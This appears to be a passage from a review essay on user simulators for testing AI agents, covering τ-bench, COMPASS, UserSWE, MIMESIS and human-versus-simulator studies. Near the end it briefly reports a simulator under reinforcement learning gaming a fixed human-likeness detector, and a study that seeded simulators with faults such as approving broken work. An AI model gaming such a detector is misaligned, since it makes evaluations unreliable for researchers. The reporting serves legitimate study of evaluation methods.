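This makes 3 × 2 × 2 × 9 = 108 types. The nine styles include an apologetic user, a long-winded one, a dramatic one and a businesslike one who writes in bullet points.

The program controls a user's mood much less closely than it controls the disclosures. One style describes someone who starts out patient but swears and makes threats as soon as the agent fails to deliver. This description stays the same on every turn, so GPT-5 determines when the agent has failed and how angry the user sounds. In this respect, the user still works like one in τ-bench.

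The axes also overlap. Two of the nine styles make the user suspicious or have the user constantly demand explanations, and the program can combine either with the "trusting" setting. Some supposedly trusting users therefore question the agent from the start.

### Errors in 198 replies

Independent annotators checked the simulated user by comparing 198 of its replies, from 45 conversations, with the instructions for each turn. In 6.1 percent of the replies, the user invented a fact, for example by asking for a gym that wasn't among its requirements. In 4.0 percent, it left out a constraint it was instructed to disclose. It wrongly reported a violation in one reply (0.5 percent).

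The paper describes these error rates as very low and repeats the second and third in its discussion, but not the first. Invented facts are probably the most harmful of the three, because the answer key doesn't contain them. If the simulator invents a request for a gym, an agent that looks for a hotel with one may miss the cheapest valid offer and fail for doing what the user asked. The 12 replies with invented facts could have affected as many as 12 of the 45 conversations, or only a few if they were concentrated in the same ones.

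The annotators also rated the replies from 1 to 5 for clarity and for fit with the conversation. The averages were 3.9 and 3.7, and at least a quarter of the replies scored 3 or lower on each scale. The error rates here count individual replies, so they can't be compared directly with the 47 percent that Barres and colleagues found for τ²-bench's airline users, which is the share of conversations with any error.

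### What the agents found, and how stable the scores are

Most closed-source agents found feasible plans in 70 to 90 percent of tasks but optimal ones in only 20 to 60 percent. They usually called the tools correctly but didn't search enough offers or make good use of what they found. Letting Claude Sonnet 4.6 write code to search the database raised the share of its plans in the top 10 percent from 57 to 66 percent.

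Despite the random draws, the average scores hardly changed between runs. Claude Sonnet 4 attempted the whole benchmark five times, and its share of optimal plans ranged from 31.9 to 35.0 percent, with a mean of 33.7. Its share of plans in the top 20 percent varied more, from 47.4 to 55.0 percent. These averages don't show whether the agent solved the same tasks each time. A measure like pass^k would, but the paper doesn't report one.

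The researchers also concluded that conversation style has a meaningful effect. They measured it with the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of an agent's success rate across the nine styles divided by its mean. The coefficient was 12.9 percent for GPT-5, 18.9 percent for Claude Opus 4, 29.6 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 43.1 percent for the small model Qwen3-8B, so GPT-5 looks the most consistent.

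The observed differences could come entirely from small samples and different success rates, so these coefficients don't show that style matters, although it may. With 281 tasks and nine styles, each style covers only about 31 conversations if each agent attempts each task once. Chance alone would then give a coefficient of about 16 percent for an agent that succeeds 55 percent of the time, as GPT-5 roughly does, and about 43 percent for one that succeeds 15 percent of the time, like Qwen3-8B.

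### Slow users and suspicious users

Agents built on both open and closed models found fewer optimal plans when users took longer to disclose all their constraints. Laban and colleagues had earlier found that models do worse when requirements arrive piece by piece, and *COMPASS* presents its result as extending that finding to more realistic tasks.

The effect is plausible, but the analysis groups conversations by the number of turns the user took, which also depends on the number of constraints. A fast user with four hidden constraints and p = 0.9 needs 4.4 turns on average, while a slow user with two and p = 0.5 needs 4. The longer conversations therefore probably include more tasks with many constraints, which are harder anyway. In the benchmark's results, most agents satisfy the constraints much less often when a task has more than seven.

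Comparing slow, medium and fast users would avoid this problem, because the program assigns speed at random, so each group should have about the same number of constraints. The paper doesn't report that comparison, so it is unclear how much of the decline comes from late disclosure.

Trust had no statistically significant effect on any of the seven agents tested. Claude Opus 4 found optimal plans for 44.1 percent of questioning users and 37.8 percent of trusting ones, while GPT-5 found them for 52.4 percent and 55.6 percent. A questioning user asks the agent to check its plan again but adds no information, so it makes sense that trust has little effect. But each agent had only about 56 questioning users, too few to rule out a ten-point difference. The overlap between trust and conversation style would also make any real effect harder to detect.

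### Does the dynamic prompt make the difference?

*COMPASS* contrasts its prompts with the "static initial prompts" of τ-bench and τ²-bench, but doesn't compare the two kinds on the same travel tasks. Its results show that a dynamic user can work, but not how well GPT-5 would have followed a static prompt with the same constraints and disclosure rules. They also don't show whether agents would have scored differently with a static user, or whether the dynamic user behaves more like a real traveller.

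*TurnFlow* is the most direct comparison, although its conversations don't involve tools. In one scenario, the user owns a bakery with two part-time employees and wants to work with a coffee shop. Over several turns, the plan grows to include daily deliveries, a staffed counter and an online store. The user finally asks for a rollout plan, and a good assistant should reply that the bakery can't manage all this. If the simulated user points out the staff shortage first, the scenario no longer tests whether the assistant would notice it.

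Three kinds of simulated user played the same 40 scenarios with the same model. The first received the whole scenario in one prompt and decided what to disclose. The second received turn-by-turn instructions that the researchers had fixed in advance. The third used a controller called BRIDGE, in which one model call read the assistant's latest reply, fixed rules chose what the user should do next, and another call wrote the message. People then judged whether the user had delivered the essential facts and the final request correctly, without contradictions or giving away the answer.

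| Simulated user | Faithful conversations out of 40 |
|---|---|
| One full prompt | 3 |
| Fixed instructions for each turn | 14 |
| Instructions that depend on the assistant's reply | 35 |

Giving the simulated user one step at a time helped, but choosing each step after reading the assistant's reply helped more. With one full prompt, the simulated user often closed the task too early or let side issues replace the final request. With fixed instructions, it sometimes omitted a key fact or contradicted an earlier message.

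The result strongly favours a controller for this type of test. But these scenarios depend on revealing facts in a particular order and hiding the answer until the end, which BRIDGE was built to do. Simulating a customer with one complaint and a broken phone requires much less control. The comparison also measures how faithful the simulated users were, not whether changing the simulator affected the assistants' scores.

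A controller may also make scores less dependent on the model that simulates the user, because its fixed rules leave that model fewer decisions. With a controller, replacing the user model with either of two others changed each assistant's pass rate by at most 4 percent on a subset of 100 scenarios. In τ-Emotion-Bench, which uses a static prompt, changing the customer model moved one agent's average by almost 27 points. The tasks are too different to attribute the whole gap to the controller.

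### A state that a language model updates

A program can only check a constraint or count disclosures if someone has defined them precisely. It is harder to write rules for beliefs, moods and trust. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Mind2Dialogue*, have a language model update an explicit record of the user's state instead. In the notation used earlier, with s for the state, each turn has two steps:

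sₜ ~ P(sₜ | g, sₜ₋₁, hₜ)

uₜ ~ P(uₜ | g, sₜ, hₜ)

The model first updates the state from the character description g, the previous state and the conversation, then writes the user's message based on the new state. The state includes slow-changing traits such as values, short-lived ones such as mood and current concerns, unresolved goals, and a history of trust. If an assistant dismisses the user's worry on turn 3, the state can still include the loss of trust on turn 10, whereas the model playing a τ-bench customer would have to infer it again from the transcript.

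A separate controller also adds instructions for one of 14 main types of behaviour, such as seeking information or asking for help with a procedure. It gives little guidance on the first turn and usually more later. Wang and colleagues compared the full simulator with a version that used the same model and character but had neither the state nor the behavioural instructions. Conversations with the full simulator explored their topics more deeply, by 0.16 standard deviations over the first five turns, 1.22 over the first 30 and 1.02 over all 40.

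This suggests that the extra structure helps most in long conversations, but the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the state from that of the behavioural instructions. A model judge assigned the scores, and greater depth doesn't prove that the user was faithful to its role. The assistant in the full simulator can also read the user's state, because the simulator is meant to produce well-informed answers for training other assistants. Some of the added depth may come from that assistant.

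An explicit state is easier to inspect than a mood implied across a transcript, but it can still be wrong. If the model incorrectly records that the user has lost trust, it carries the mistake into the next update. COMPASS's program avoids this problem for hotel prices by looking them up, but no database records whether a user is still worried.

### Personas from real coding sessions

The trust and checking percentages in *COMPASS* are design choices rather than measurements. *UserSWE* (Wu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) instead takes its frequencies from an analysis of 20,859 real sessions with a commercial coding assistant used inside a company. In its 72 tasks, an agent repairs software while talking to a simulated developer.

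Their eight personas combine two ways of describing the problem, clear or vague, with four positions on its cause. The developer offers no cause, the correct cause, a mistaken one that they drop after a reasoned objection, or a mistaken one that they defend until they see hard evidence. If exported dates are a day early because the program converts the time zone twice, a vague developer with no theory might say, "The export looks off." A clear but stubborn one might say that the dates are a day early, the time zone is fine and the template is to blame.

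Of the 13,530 sessions in which the code changed, 53 percent opened with a clear description and no cause, 23 percent with a vague description and no cause, and 19 percent with a clear description and the correct cause. The other five personas together made up less than 4 percent. Wu and colleagues also measured how often developers switched personas between turns, with separate transition probabilities for each opening persona. Before testing, a program draws a sequence of personas for each task, and every agent is tested with the same sequence.

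A fixed sequence controls how the developer speaks, but what the developer reveals still depends on the agent. If the agent asks a question, the developer answers it. Otherwise, the developer mentions the most serious failure remaining after the latest tests, then less central requirements.

Wu and colleagues tested whether this matters by running four agents on 50 tasks, both with the changing user and with one who was always clear and correct about the cause. Agents score higher for solving a task in fewer turns. With a limit of five turns, an agent earns 1 for solving the task on the first turn, 0.8 for solving it on the second, and 0 for failing. A turn without a code change counts as half a turn.

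| Agent | Always clear and correct | Changing persona | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.688 | 0.668 | −0.020 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.656 | 0.580 | −0.076 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.628 | 0.562 | −0.066 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.428 | 0.470 | +0.042 |

Three agents did worse with the changing persona, but the ranking of the four agents stayed the same. With 50 tasks, the smallest differences could easily be due to chance. The experiment also changes two things at once, because the user varies from turn to turn and is often less helpful. A user who is vague throughout, or who is clear but never mentions the cause, might lower the scores just as much. Varying the persona during the conversation may therefore matter less than choosing realistic personas.

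The ideal user is rare. Users stayed clear and correct for five consecutive turns on the same problem in only 0.72 percent of the recorded sessions. This is partly because some sessions were too short, but the share was only 2.81 percent among sessions that lasted long enough.

### What the extra control costs

A static user needs one model call per reply. BRIDGE averaged 17.2 calls and 9.1 turns per conversation, because it reads the assistant's reply in one call and writes the user's message in another. COMPASS needs a database in which a program can check every constraint. Wu and colleagues spent 50 hours reviewing simulated messages. When a message failed, they changed the rules, the prompt or the available information and regenerated it.

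Their evaluation can also cost far more than the agent it tests. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash cost an average of 4.3 yuan per task, while the two models that judge its work and write the developer's messages cost a median of about 72 and 30 yuan. Much of the evaluation cost goes to grading, so a simpler dynamic user would be cheaper.

A more complex simulator can also go wrong in more ways. In UserSWE, the model that writes the developer's next message also sees the test results, so it has to keep them out of the message. A second model reviews the first model's decisions and rewrote 40.9 percent of them, although many of its objections concerned the grading. In one case, the draft message contained details from the evaluation, and the reviewer reduced it to something the developer could have noticed, namely that a saved name still began with "Mr."

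The assumptions behind a dynamic user are easier to find than those inside a language model, but they can still be wrong. Wu and colleagues measured how often each persona occurs, but defined the eight personas themselves and used a language model to label the sessions. The sequence of personas also doesn't depend on the agent, so the simulated developer can become clearer on a given turn even if the agent asked nothing. A real developer may become clearer because the agent asked a good question.

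How spontaneous the simulated user remains depends on whether the program fixes an outcome or a rule for reacting. Tennenholtz, Meshi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Controllable User Simulation* with four shoe-shopping assistants. They trained one simulator with labels taken from finished conversations, such as "ends frustrated". Another started with a mood and a patience profile and updated its state on each turn. The table shows the percentage of conversations in which the user became frustrated.

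| Assistant | People | Label "ends frustrated" | Updated state, average patience | Updated state, low patience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry, wordy expert | 13.4 | 77.4 | 14.8 | 38.6 |
| Sympathetic listener | 8.1 | 78.0 | 9.8 | 9.8 |
| Very brief adviser | 11.9 | 75.6 | 16.6 | 32.4 |
| Enthusiastic rambler | 8.9 | 75.2 | 11.0 | 14.6 |

With the label, about three quarters of users became frustrated no matter how well the assistant behaved, so the test couldn't show which assistant was better at calming people down. With the updated state, impatient users became frustrated about four times as often with the dry expert as with the sympathetic listener. Frustration rates in the average-patience version were also close to those of real people. A static prompt could describe low patience too, so this comparison is stronger evidence for using rules instead of fixed outcomes than for using dynamic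 prompts instead of static ones.

Tennenholtz and colleagues also trained simulators on chatbot logs and found that updating the state corrected most of the excess conversation length but barely changed how often the simulators refined their requests. People in the logs wrote an average of 4.3 messages and refined their requests step by step in 48.4 percent of conversations. A simulator with a fixed summary of the conversation averaged 7.4 messages and refined its requests in 28.7 percent of conversations, while one with an updated state averaged 4.8 messages and refined its requests in 30.2 percent.

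## What happens when real people take the simulator's place

Most of the experiments so far compare a simulated customer with its prompt or with another simulated customer. Two studies from 2026 replaced the simulated customer in τ-bench with people, kept the agent the same, and measured how the conversations and scores changed.

### 451 people and 31 simulated users

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, recruited 451 people in the United States through Prolific, a platform for paid online studies. Each participant saw a τ-bench task instruction and some role-playing rules in a side panel, chatted with the agent as that customer, typed a stop command when the task seemed finished, and then took a survey about the agent. Three separate groups each covered all 165 tasks, which produced 495 conversations. The researchers then had 31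 language models play the same customers. They used GPT-5.2 as the agent throughout.

Paid participants can be careless, so the researchers used GPT-5 to check whether each person had followed the instruction and answered the survey seriously, and kept only the conversations that passed. In a trial on 51 conversations that one researcher had graded by hand, GPT-5 accepted 36, of which 34 were good, but it also rejected 6 good ones. The people in the final data are therefore probably better at role-playing than the average participant.

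The agent succeeded in 63.6 percent of the conversations with people. It did better when most of the general-purpose models played the user, reaching 77.8 percent with one of them. The human figure has a margin of error of about four points either way, so chance can't explain the 14-point gap, although this is the largest gap among many simulators. Zhou and colleagues describe the simulated users as an "easy mode" for the agent.

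### How people write to the agent

In one retail task, the customer Daiki Johnson wants to return an air purifier. When the agent asks for his name, zip code and order number, the human participant types "Daiki Johnson 80273". GPT-4o, playing the same customer, answers in full sentences, adds that it unfortunately doesn't remember the order number, and later confirms the item, the order and the refund method in one message. The human participant needs eight turns to complete the task, while GPT-4o needs three.

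This difference appears across the whole data set. Only 1.0 percent of GPT-4o's messages had three words or fewer, compared with 29.0 percent of people's. GPT-4o used a polite expression such as "please" or "thanks" in 49.0 percent of its messages, compared with 15.3 percent for people. It also sounded unsure twice as often as people did, in 14.6 percent of messages compared with 7.3 percent.

People and models also react differently when something goes wrong. In an airline task, the agent opened the wrong reservation. The participant wrote "Wrong reservation" and repeated it. GPT-4o apologised, asked for help finding the right one, and told the agent to add three bags to a reservation that the agent had just said was for a different trip. Such politeness can change the final database as well as the tone. Across all tasks, GPT-4o changed its approach in 19.1 percent of messages, compared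 with 8.4 percent for people. People were more likely to accuse the agent of being useless or unfair.

The figures for reactions are less certain than the others because they come from a program that searched every user message for particular words and phrases, whether or not the agent had just made a mistake. A customer who writes "instead" for an unrelated reason therefore counts as changing approach.

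### A similarity index with six parts

To summarise such differences, Zhou and colleagues built the User-Sim Index. It starts with single features, such as the share of short messages. If M is the simulator's value for a feature and H is the human value, the similarity is

100 × 2 min(M, H) / (M + H)

The score is 100 when the two values are equal. GPT-4o scores 100 × 2 × 1.0 / (1.0 + 29.0) = 6.7 for short messages and 47.6 for politeness. A model scores 67 whether it does something twice as often as people or half as often.

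Averages of these features give four scores: communication style (D1), information pattern (D2), clarification (D3) and reaction to trouble (D4). The fifth part uses the calibration error E, which is the average gap in percentage points between the agent's success rates with simulated users and with people, over groups of tasks of similar difficulty. The sixth part, V, measures how closely the simulated users' survey answers match those of people who rated the same agent. The index is the plain average:

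USI = (D1 + D2 + D3 + D4 + (100 − E) + V) / 6

The researchers also compared the three groups of people with each other, to show how high a simulator could reasonably score.

| User | Style | Information | Clarification | Reaction | Ratings | Calibration error | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, compared with other people | 87.4 | 97.9 | 88.0 | 93.5 | 97.4 | 8.1 | 92.7 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 45.1 | 86.6 | 74.5 | 87.6 | 74.3 | 11.9 | 76.0 |
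| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 51.6 | 88.9 | 68.2 | 76.9 | 73.7 | 11.1 | 74.7 |
| GPT-4o | 31.5 | 84.4 | 74.6 | 72.4 | 73.7 | 9.6 | 71.2 |
| UserLM-8B | 30.8 | 50.8 | 56.8 | 80.0 | 67.4 | 14.0 | 62.0 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 32.6 | 71.9 | 46.6 | 44.9 | 73.4 | 13.9 | 59.2 |

DeepSeek V3.1, the best simulator, scores 16.7 points below the human level on the index. Most of the gap comes from communication style, or how the customers write (about 7 points), and from their survey ratings of the agent (about 4 points). Calibration, which concerns how often the agent succeeds, contributes less than one point.

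Calibration error is also expected to be well above zero even when the true success rates are identical. With 165 tasks in five equal groups and one conversation per task on each side, chance alone can produce an average gap of up to about 10 points. The 8.1-point error between groups of people could therefore be mostly noise, and GPT-4o's 9.6 points are hard to distinguish from noise.

More capable models were not reliably better at playing customers. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 61.7, well below the older Gemini 2.0 Flash, and Claude Opus 4 scored about ten points less than the small model Qwen2.5 7B. OpenAI's models were the exception, with scores that tended to rise with general ability. When Gemini 3.1 Pro replaced GPT-5.2 as the agent, the ranking of five simulated users stayed largely the same, though no people talked to the new agent.

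The index compares averages, so a simulator could match all of them while individual simulated customers pursue the wrong goal. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (Zhou, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well such measures detect faults by deliberately giving simulated users ten of them, including approving broken work, stopping early and favouring one agent. Measures adapted from the User-Sim study detected none of the ten, while those from three other evaluation methods detected five or six. The test used sessions in which people and agents make things like web apps and games, so the adapted measures might do better on the customer-service tasks they were designed for. Even so, a high index is weak evidence that any particular simulated conversation is sound.

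### The reward and the customer's own verdict

The survey also shows that customers' opinions hardly agree with τ-bench's automatic reward, which depends on the final database and a few required strings. Participants judged 70.6 percent of the conversations with a reward of 0 to be successful, and 33 percent of those with a reward of 1 to be unsuccessful or only partly successful. They were therefore about as likely to judge a conversation successful when the agent failed the automatic check as when it passed.

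Zhou and colleagues conclude that the reward misses most of what users care about. But customers' judgments are imperfect too, because customers can't see the database. If an agent returns the wrong item and writes "Your return is complete", the customer has no reason to complain. Some rewards of 0 are also wrong because the airline tasks have known faults. The survey had a separate answer for cases where the agent refused a request because of a policy and clearly explained the refusal. The reward was 1 in 81 percent of those cases, so some of the apparent disagreement may come from correct refusals.

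Language models' ratings of the same conversations did not fill this gap. On a scale from 0 to 2, GPT-5.1 rated the agent 1.11 points higher than people did for seeming human. It also gave higher ratings for willingness to use the agent again, but rated task success slightly lower than people did.

### Eighteen retail tasks in four countries

Seshadri and colleagues used fewer tasks but a wider range of people. Before recruiting anyone, they tested how much the choice of user model affects the agent's success rate. With GPT-4o as the agent on all 115 retail tasks, the rate was 67.0 percent when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9 percent when Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. The rates with GPT-4o and Kimi K2 Thinking as the customer were in between. This 9-point range is smaller than the 15.2 points that Jain and Sandhu found with seven simulated users, but still large enough to reorder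 agents with similar scores.

To choose tasks for the human study, the researchers ran each retail task five times with GPT-4o as both agent and user. They sorted the tasks into six difficulty levels by number of successes, from zero to five, and chose three from each level. They removed names and character traits from the instructions so that nobody had to imitate a "detail-oriented" customer. Participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria then each completed four tasks with the same agent. Most groups had about 40 people.

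US participants succeeded in 45.2 percent of their conversations. The simulated rate over the 18 tasks is 50 percent by design, because the six levels from 0 to 100 percent are equally represented. The overall difference is thus only about five points, but it conceals larger differences in opposite directions. The calibration error brings these out:

E = Σ wᵢ |hᵢ − sᵢ|

Here hᵢ is the agent's success rate with people at difficulty level i, sᵢ is its success rate with simulated users, and wᵢ is the share of human conversations at that level. On the hardest tasks, the agent never succeeded with simulated users but had a 30.8 percent success rate with people. At the level where it succeeded with simulated users 60 percent of the time, its success rate with people was 39.0 percent, or 21.0 points lower. With equal weights, the error for these two levels is (30.8 + 21.0) / 2 = 25.9 points. It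 would be only about 5 points if positive and negative gaps could cancel out. Over all six levels, the error for US participants was 15.1 points.

### Are the hardest tasks really easier with people?

Seshadri and colleagues conclude that simulated users understate success on the hardest tasks and overstate it on moderately difficult ones. The first conclusion is less secure than the second, because five runs are too few to establish that a task is impossible. A task with a true success rate of 20 percent has about a 33 percent chance (0.8⁵) of failing all five runs and being placed at the 0 percent level. It would probably do better in any new set of conversations, whether with people or with the same simulated user, because of regression to the mean.

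To estimate roughly how much regression to the mean might matter, suppose the true success rates of the retail tasks were spread evenly between 0 and 100 percent. Tasks that failed five times out of five would then have an average true rate of 1/7, or about 14 percent, and the gap on these hardest tasks would shrink from 31 to about 17 points. Tasks with three successes in five would have an average true rate of 57 percent, so their gap would shrink only from 21 to 18 points. The real spread is unlikely to be so even, but regression to the mean could plausibly explain a large part of the 31-point gap and very little of the 21-point gap.

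The researchers' follow-up supports this reading. They reran the 18 tasks with an instruction to limit polite phrases, and 11 tasks changed difficulty level. They take this as a sign that difficulty is sensitive to the prompt. But under the same assumption of evenly spread rates, chance alone would move about 11 of the 18 tasks in a repeat with an identical prompt. New simulated runs, with the tasks kept at their original levels, would show how much of the gap remains. The User-Sim study has steadier difficulty labels because it averages each task's success over all its simulators.

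### Dialect groups and the source of failures

The US participants were either White people who described their everyday English as mostly Standard American English or Black people who described theirs as mostly African American Vernacular English. The agent succeeded on 50.6 percent of the first group's tasks and 39.4 percent of the second's. The difference remained statistically significant after adjustment for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. Among participants aged 55 and over, the rates were 52.1 and 33.4 percent, but one of those groups had only 22 people. Because race and dialect coincide, the study can't show whether the agent has trouble with the dialect itself.

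Among people aged 18 to 34, the success rate was 46.2 percent in India, 43.7 percent in Nigeria and 43.5 percent in Kenya. The differences between countries were not statistically significant.

The calibration error was 11.7 points for speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 for speakers of African American Vernacular English. Part of this gap arises because the simulated success rate of 50 percent happens to be close to the first group's average and far from the second's. The more serious problem for a company that tests an agent only with simulated users is that one generic customer produces one success rate, so the company never sees the difference between the groups.

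When a conversation with a real person fails, the user can be at fault rather than the agent. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulated users. The user alone caused 62.2 percent of the failures with people and 40.0 percent of those with simulated users. The agent alone caused 24.5 percent and 48.9 percent, respectively.

Real customers would also make some of these errors, such as giving an ambiguous answer, but others may occur only because the participant is acting. For example, one of the 18 tasks is to exchange both a skateboard and a garden hose. If the participant forgets the hose, the reward is 0, but a real customer who wanted a new hose would be more likely to remember it, or could come back the next day. A lower success rate with people therefore partly reflects how well they play an assigned role, and not only how much harder real customers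 are to serve.

### Trying to repair the prompt

Zhou and colleagues used their findings to write a new prompt for GPT-5-mini, meant to keep simulated customers from being too polite and revealing too much. It asks the model to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty, ask questions, push back and show frustration after errors. They compared it with the standard prompt on 25 airline and 25 retail tasks.

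| Measure | People | Standard prompt | New prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polite messages | 11.0% | 44.0% | 28.0% |
| Share of words in the first two messages | 32.0% | 43.0% | 38.0% |
| Messages expressing uncertainty | 6.0% | 7.0% | 13.0% |
| Messages with a long dash | 1.7% | 59.0% | 73.0% |
| Messages with emotional words | 1.3% | 1.3% | 0.7% |
| Messages that change approach | 12.0% | 8.0% | 6.0% |
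| Calibration error, in points | – | 18 | 29 |
| Similarity index | – | 70.9 | 64.6 |

The new prompt made the customer less polite and somewhat slower to disclose information, but also too uncertain. The instruction to show frustration had no visible effect, since emotional words became rarer. The index fell by 6.3 points overall.

Zhou and colleagues caution that such a small first experiment shows only that closing the gap through prompting isn't straightforward, not that it's impossible. This caution is justified because nearly all of the fall comes from the reaction score, which dropped from 73.6 to 50.1, and from calibration. The reaction score depends on rare events. Emotional messages fell from 1.3 to 0.7 percent, a difference of only a few messages in 50 conversations, but this lowered the score by about 10 points. With so few tasks, chance alone can also produce calibration errors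 of up to about 18 points.

The new prompt was static, too, and the prompt-only users in *Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents* also seemed to follow instructions about impatience poorly. Nobody has yet compared the human conversations on these tasks to those of a simulated user that has separate modules for such reactions.

Seshadri and colleagues tried smaller changes, also with mixed results. Limiting polite phrases reduced the calibration error by 4.9 points for speakers of African American Vernacular English and by 6.2 for Indian participants, but raised it by 2.4 for speakers of Standard American English. Giving the simulated customer a typical name and a home city reduced the error by 7.9 points for India but raised it by 8.6 for Kenya. Much of this variation may again be noise, because they sorted the tasks into new difficulty levels after every change.

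### Models trained to act as users

Another approach is to train a model on what people write to AI systems, so that it can produce the user's side of a conversation. The first such models did badly on τ-bench. In the User-Sim study, the indices of four models trained for simulation or human-like behaviour ranged from 46.9 to 67.2. The agent succeeded less often with these models than with people, probably because they couldn't follow complicated instructions. UserLM-8B, for instance, sometimes opened the conversation by introducing itself as the customer-service agent.

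Newer simulators are much better. *MIMESIS* (Phan, Huynh and colleagues, 2026), a project at Meta, trained a small general model in three steps. The model first learned to predict the next human message in 21.2 million examples. It then trained on 2,155 conversations whose users had explained why they wrote each message and what they thought of the replies. Finally, reinforcement learning rewarded it for showing 13 awkward but realistic habits at plausible moments, such as judging an answer by an unstated standard.

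The table compares this model with others on τ-bench. The index has only five parts here because Phan and colleagues had no survey answers for the new conversations.

| User | Style | Reaction | Calibration error | Five-part index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, compared with other people | 87.4 | 93.5 | 8.1 | 91.8 |
| Osim-8B | 62.1 | 90.5 | 13.5 | 80.4 |
| MIMESIS-9B | 51.8 | 92.5 | 6.9 | 80.2 |
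| GPT-5.5 | 55.2 | 82.8 | 18.8 | 76.7 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 48.1 | 60.5 | 20.8 | 69.3 |

Osim-8B comes from *OdysSim* (2026), a project that trains models on many kinds of human behaviour. Like MIMESIS-9B, it beats far larger general models, mostly through its reactions to trouble and its calibration, but neither model comes close to people in style.

Phan and colleagues report that a GPT-5.5 agent succeeded with 63.6 percent of people and 82.4 to 84.4 percent of customers played by three leading general models. But the User-Sim study measured the same 63.6 percent with GPT-5.2 as the agent, and the other human figures in the two studies also match. If Phan and colleagues reused the older human results, some of the roughly 20-point gap reflects a better agent. The low calibration error of MIMESIS-9B would also be ambiguous, because it would mean that a newer agent fails with this simulated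 user about as often as an older agent failed with people.

Such a simulator can also be used to train agents. Agents trained with MIMESIS-9B averaged 29.5 points across eight environments, compared with 26.1 for agents trained with GPT-5.5. The agents were tested with nine other simulated users, so the result shows that their skill carries over to unfamiliar simulators, but does not yet show that it carries over to people.

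Gul and colleagues trained UserLM-2.0 to both stay on task and sound natural. During reinforcement learning, an automatic judge checks how much of the task the simulator has conveyed, and a small detector is trained to distinguish the simulator's messages from those of real users. The detector is retrained every 25 steps because, when it was fixed, the simulator settled on a narrow range of message lengths that got past that detector but few others.

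A conversation counts as valid if it conveys at least 80 percent of the task, ends properly, avoids basic faults such as copying the instruction, and is classified as human by at least one of three detectors. By this measure, 46.2 percent of UserLM-2.0's conversations were valid, compared with 14.1 percent for the best earlier simulator, 6.7 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 80.2 percent for held-out human conversations. The gap between UserLM-2.0 and people widens as tasks get larger. When a task had seven pieces of information, 13 percent of UserLM-2.0's conversations were valid, compared with 82 percent of people's. UserLM-2.0 also used 59 words to convey each piece, while people used 34.

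All of these conversations come from chatbot logs without tools, databases or business rules. The human conversations also have an advantage, because each task description was extracted from one of them. UserLM-2.0 may simulate τ-bench customers well, but it hasn't yet been shown to keep track of conditions like Sophia Silva's price limit and seat preferences.

### One written task for people and models

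Participants in both τ-bench studies, like the simulated users, were assigned a written task that didn't change during the conversation. The studies therefore isolate the effect of replacing the simulator with a person. They don't show whether changing the prompt mid-conversation would make a simulated user more realistic, or how customers behave when their own money is at stake.

The fixed text showed participants their zip code, alternatives and final preference from the start, yet they revealed information more slowly than most models. This adds to the evidence that premature disclosure comes partly from the model. However, the role-playing rules for people were not identical to the simulator's prompt, and participants in the User-Sim study could also see traces of the agent's tool calls, which are hidden from the simulated user.

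Both research teams want to keep using simulated users. Zhou and colleagues argue that simulators remain valuable for fast, repeatable experiments and for comparing many models, which would be expensive to do with people each time. They recommend comparing agents broadly with simulators, then having people complete a smaller set of tasks that covers every domain and both easy and hard cases. They also recommend reporting whether the agents' ranking stays the same with people, and using different human conversations to improve a simulator and to evaluate it. Seshadri and colleagues add that benchmarks should use several user models and, where possible, check the results with people from different backgrounds.

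Each study had people talk to only one agent, so the results show that simulated users can distort an agent's score, but not that they rank agents incorrectly. The ranking check would fill that gap. If a simulator made every agent look 14 points better, it would mislead a business about how many customers its agent will fail, but it would still identify the best agent.
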